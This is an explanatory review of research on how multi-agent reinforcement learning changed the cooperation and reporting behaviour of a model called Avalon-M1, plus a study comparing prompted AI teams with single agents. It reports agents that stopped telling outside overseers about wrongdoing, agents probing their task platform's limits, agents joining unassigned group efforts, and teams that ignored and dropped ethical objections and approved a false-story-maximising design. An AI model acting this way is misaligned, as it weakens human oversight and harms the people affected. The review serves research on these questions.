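The high rate with punishment doesn't show concern for the group, because a selfish agent would also give to avoid being punished. The collapse without punishment is also easy to overinterpret, because giving was almost the same at step 200 as at step 50, and the peak of 81% comes from a single checkpoint. Seven of the ten checkpoints are from the last 36 steps, so the tests provide little evidence of how giving changed earlier in training. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) note a similar decline within games between people in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where contributions usually start fairly high and fall over repeated rounds.

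The clearest trend came from a stag hunt. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose between hare, which guaranteed four tokens, and stag, which paid more, but only if at least six agents chose it. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, and the average number of rounds in which the group coordinated fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

Choosing hare doesn't show that an agent is selfish. If fewer than five of the other seven agents are going to hunt the stag, the hunt will fail whatever the last agent does, and an agent that wants the highest group total should take the four tokens. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. At step 50, 84% of agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, and from step 150 at least 96% did. Explicitly self-interested language did not become more common. (That is weak evidence about motives, since the silent agents in the s³ experiments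 hardly ever wrote about reward either.)

Failure in one round also seems to have led to failure in the next. If every agent had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, at least six of the eight would have chosen it in only 24% of rounds. Groups actually reached six in about half of the rounds, which suggests that some groups kept hunting together while others gave up. In one run at step 180, agents pointed out that only four had chosen stag in the first round and concluded that six were unlikely to choose it in the second.

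#### Rival teams

Another game best tested whether agents favour their own group. Eight agents in two teams each divided tokens between keeping them, helping their own team, harming the other team and contributing to a pool that benefited all eight. At step 50 of training, agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. This share fell to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12% by the end.

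Agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent on attacks. The share of their tokens that they kept rose from 20% to between 47% and 58%, while the share they spent on their own team rose less, from at most 24% to between 30% and 50%. They never put more than 1% into the common pool.

These results don't fit any of the hypotheses neatly. Growing concern for groups in general should have led agents to put more into the common pool, although how much more depends on the payoff of each option. Growing concern for their own group fits the increase in spending on teammates, but agents kept an even larger share for themselves. The decline in attacks doesn't show goodwill towards the rival team, because an agent that keeps its tokens for itself also stops attacking.

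#### Shared fish and scarce air

In a fishing game, agents at every checkpoint requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota. The stock never collapsed, and no agent reported another to the authority available for this. However, the game gave agents the quota, so they could do well by following it, whatever they cared about.

In a scenario about self-sacrifice, eight crew members shared a limited supply of air, and two had to leave for the other six to survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. The average number of unnecessary deaths per run fell from 0.73 at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. Agents picked in the crew's own lottery complied 61% of the time at step 50 and 77% at step 170.

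The arrangement first failed at step 200. In two of 30 runs, the crew drew lots, but most of the agents chosen declined to go and nobody replaced them, so the air ran out with six or seven still aboard. The group and the chosen agents had each left the decision to the other. One chosen agent, for example, had said it was happy to leave if the group thought it should.

Agents that cared only about their own survival would not have left in the earlier runs. Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made Avalon-M1's cooperation more conditional, rather than making the model simply selfish or simply devoted to the group. Cooperation held up when other agents could enforce it or when it brought a benefit within the episode, and declined when it depended on trust. The stag hunt results support this conclusion most clearly, while the public-goods results support it only in comparison with the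 peak at step 100.

### Refusing to take part and reporting to humans

Three further scenarios tested what agents do when something is wrong inside their own group. In the first, agents could take control from a human committee, petition the committee, or raise concerns with an independent inspector-general. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report for a product with a known fire risk, knowing that refusing could cost them a bonus. In the third, agents faced an evaluation task they could not solve, and other agents planted by the experimenters pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for the task.

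The agents almost always refused to take part. None of the 2,400 agents in the takeover scenario revoked the committee's control, and none joined the cyberattack. At least 99% of the engineers at each checkpoint refused to sign. Agents were much less consistent about telling anyone outside the group.

| Scenario | What counts as reporting | Step 50 | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Share of runs with a concern filed to the inspector-general | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
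| Doctored report | Share of engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | Share of runs in which an agent told the evaluation team | 77% | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 |

Agents mostly still recognised the problem after they had stopped reporting it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, although by then almost none did. By step 200, the share of runs in which an agent considered it had fallen to 70%. The last three checkpoints in this scenario are not strictly comparable with the others, because Zarov and colleagues had to change the model that controlled the planted agents.

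The agents refused to take part but kept the matter to themselves, which is close to how agents concerned for their own group would behave. Zarov and colleagues call this organisational insularity. They hypothesise that the agents learned to deal with matters inside the organisation because training never rewarded them for reporting to someone external. That would not require any loyalty to the group. An agent under a deadline gains nothing by writing to an outsider who can't raise the score, and a habit of ignoring outsiders could persist when a report would matter.

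A missing reward may explain why reporting was low, but it doesn't explain why the engineers' reporting rate rose again by about 30 percentage points between steps 170 and 190. Zarov and colleagues describe no new reward for reporting, so some other influence must have raised it. Such a large change in 20 steps is also a reason to be careful when comparing any two checkpoints.

The high refusal rates come from scenarios where the wrongdoing was easy to recognise. During training, some agents tested the limits of the platform that ran their tasks instead of working on the tasks. Zarov and colleagues found such probing in 25 environments, but no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Refusing openly harmful requests in tests evidently did not stop agents from probing the platform during their ordinary work.

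Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports. Training one organisation with such a reward and another without it would test their hypothesis directly. The reward would need to be designed as carefully as a bonus for delegating, because agents could earn it by reporting problems that don't exist.

### Why the shared reward may not be the cause

All these results come from one training run. Thirty test runs per checkpoint in the oversight scenarios can show that two checkpoints behave differently, but not that a second training run would produce the same changes. Without a matched single-agent training run, the results also can't show whether the collective reward is needed to explain the decline in reporting to outsiders, since a lone agent might have stopped reporting too.

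The tests also lack a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues note in *s³* that Avalon-M1 was first fine-tuned on another model's transcripts, and that the study does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. The behaviour at step 50 could therefore come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or the original base model.

Another possible explanation is that training taught the model to reason for longer. In the stag hunt, agents wrote about 700 words of reasoning at earlier checkpoints and 1,100 at later ones, where they coordinated less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect without any training. When GPT-4o reasoned through five or six steps before playing a single round of a public-goods game, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and more steps did not restore it.

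Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared models in a repeated game with seven agents, who received 20 tokens each round and could choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Four conventional models gave an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens, and the reasoning models gave 5.4 to 12.6. But the amount of reasoning does not explain all of the difference, because o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, gave more at its highest reasoning setting (12.6 tokens) than at its lowest (9.3). Longer reasoning also doesn't readily explain why Avalon-M1's giving partly recovered near the end of training.

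The objective that heavily penalises ruin in tasks such as trading could also have made the agents cautious. An agent that learned caution there might prefer a guaranteed hare to an uncertain stag, even if it had been trained alone. The mix of tasks also changed during the run, because the algorithm favoured environments where rewards were changing and the researchers added new environments. This might explain why some behaviours rose and then fell. The study did not test either possibility.

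### Teams that were only prompted to cooperate

Agents can pursue a common goal without a designed team score. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately during an evaluation in July 2026 joined group efforts that nobody had assigned, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

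Designers can also give agents a common goal through instructions alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams set up this way with single agents running on the same model. They prompted each agent with a role and did not train the agents together, so training on a team score can't explain their results.

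The experiment used 12 tasks, chosen because their business goals conflicted with ethical guidelines. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits from loans. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In the other two, an AI software team built a system for recommending news and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. False stories attracted more views than true ones, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

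A language model scored each consultancy proposal for business value and for ethics. The business criteria included innovation and cost savings, and the ethics criteria came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured usefulness by article views or cost per patient, and ethics by the share of false stories recommended or sepsis cases missed. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the teams' average score minus the single agents' average score, for two Claude models.

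| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams were more useful and less ethical than single agents in all three rows. Part of the ethics gap in the consultancy arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received full marks for ethics. Leaving refusals out reduced the gap by 22%. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, giving them an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. The automatic judge's gap was larger, with averages of 0.85 and 0.42.

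The teams' records suggest several explanations. A manager divided the task, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, often contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but their colleagues ignored them and later dropped them from the emails. Shen and colleagues also suggest that having a reviewer led each agent to treat ethics as someone else's responsibility. In one news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised false stories, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

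A simpler explanation is that the teams were better at their assigned job. In the software tasks, no program could get the best score on both business and ethics, so a team that explored more designs could reach a higher business score by scoring lower on ethics. In the sepsis task, teams tried a wider variety of approaches than single agents. This explanation is compatible with the others, because a team that no longer considers an ethical constraint has more designs to choose from. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

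The gap also varies with the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained as large as before in news recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, single agents already scored low on ethics, while teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. How the agents were organised mattered less than the choice of model. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, differences in reporting lines and contact lists had only small effects on the scores.

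Working in groups might also have discouraged Avalon-M1's agents from reporting to humans, since each could leave the report to another agent. But the agents worked in groups at every checkpoint, so this cannot by itself explain why reporting fell during training. Testing a single agent in the same scenarios at each checkpoint would show whether training had made agents less willing to report at all, or only more inclined to leave it to others.
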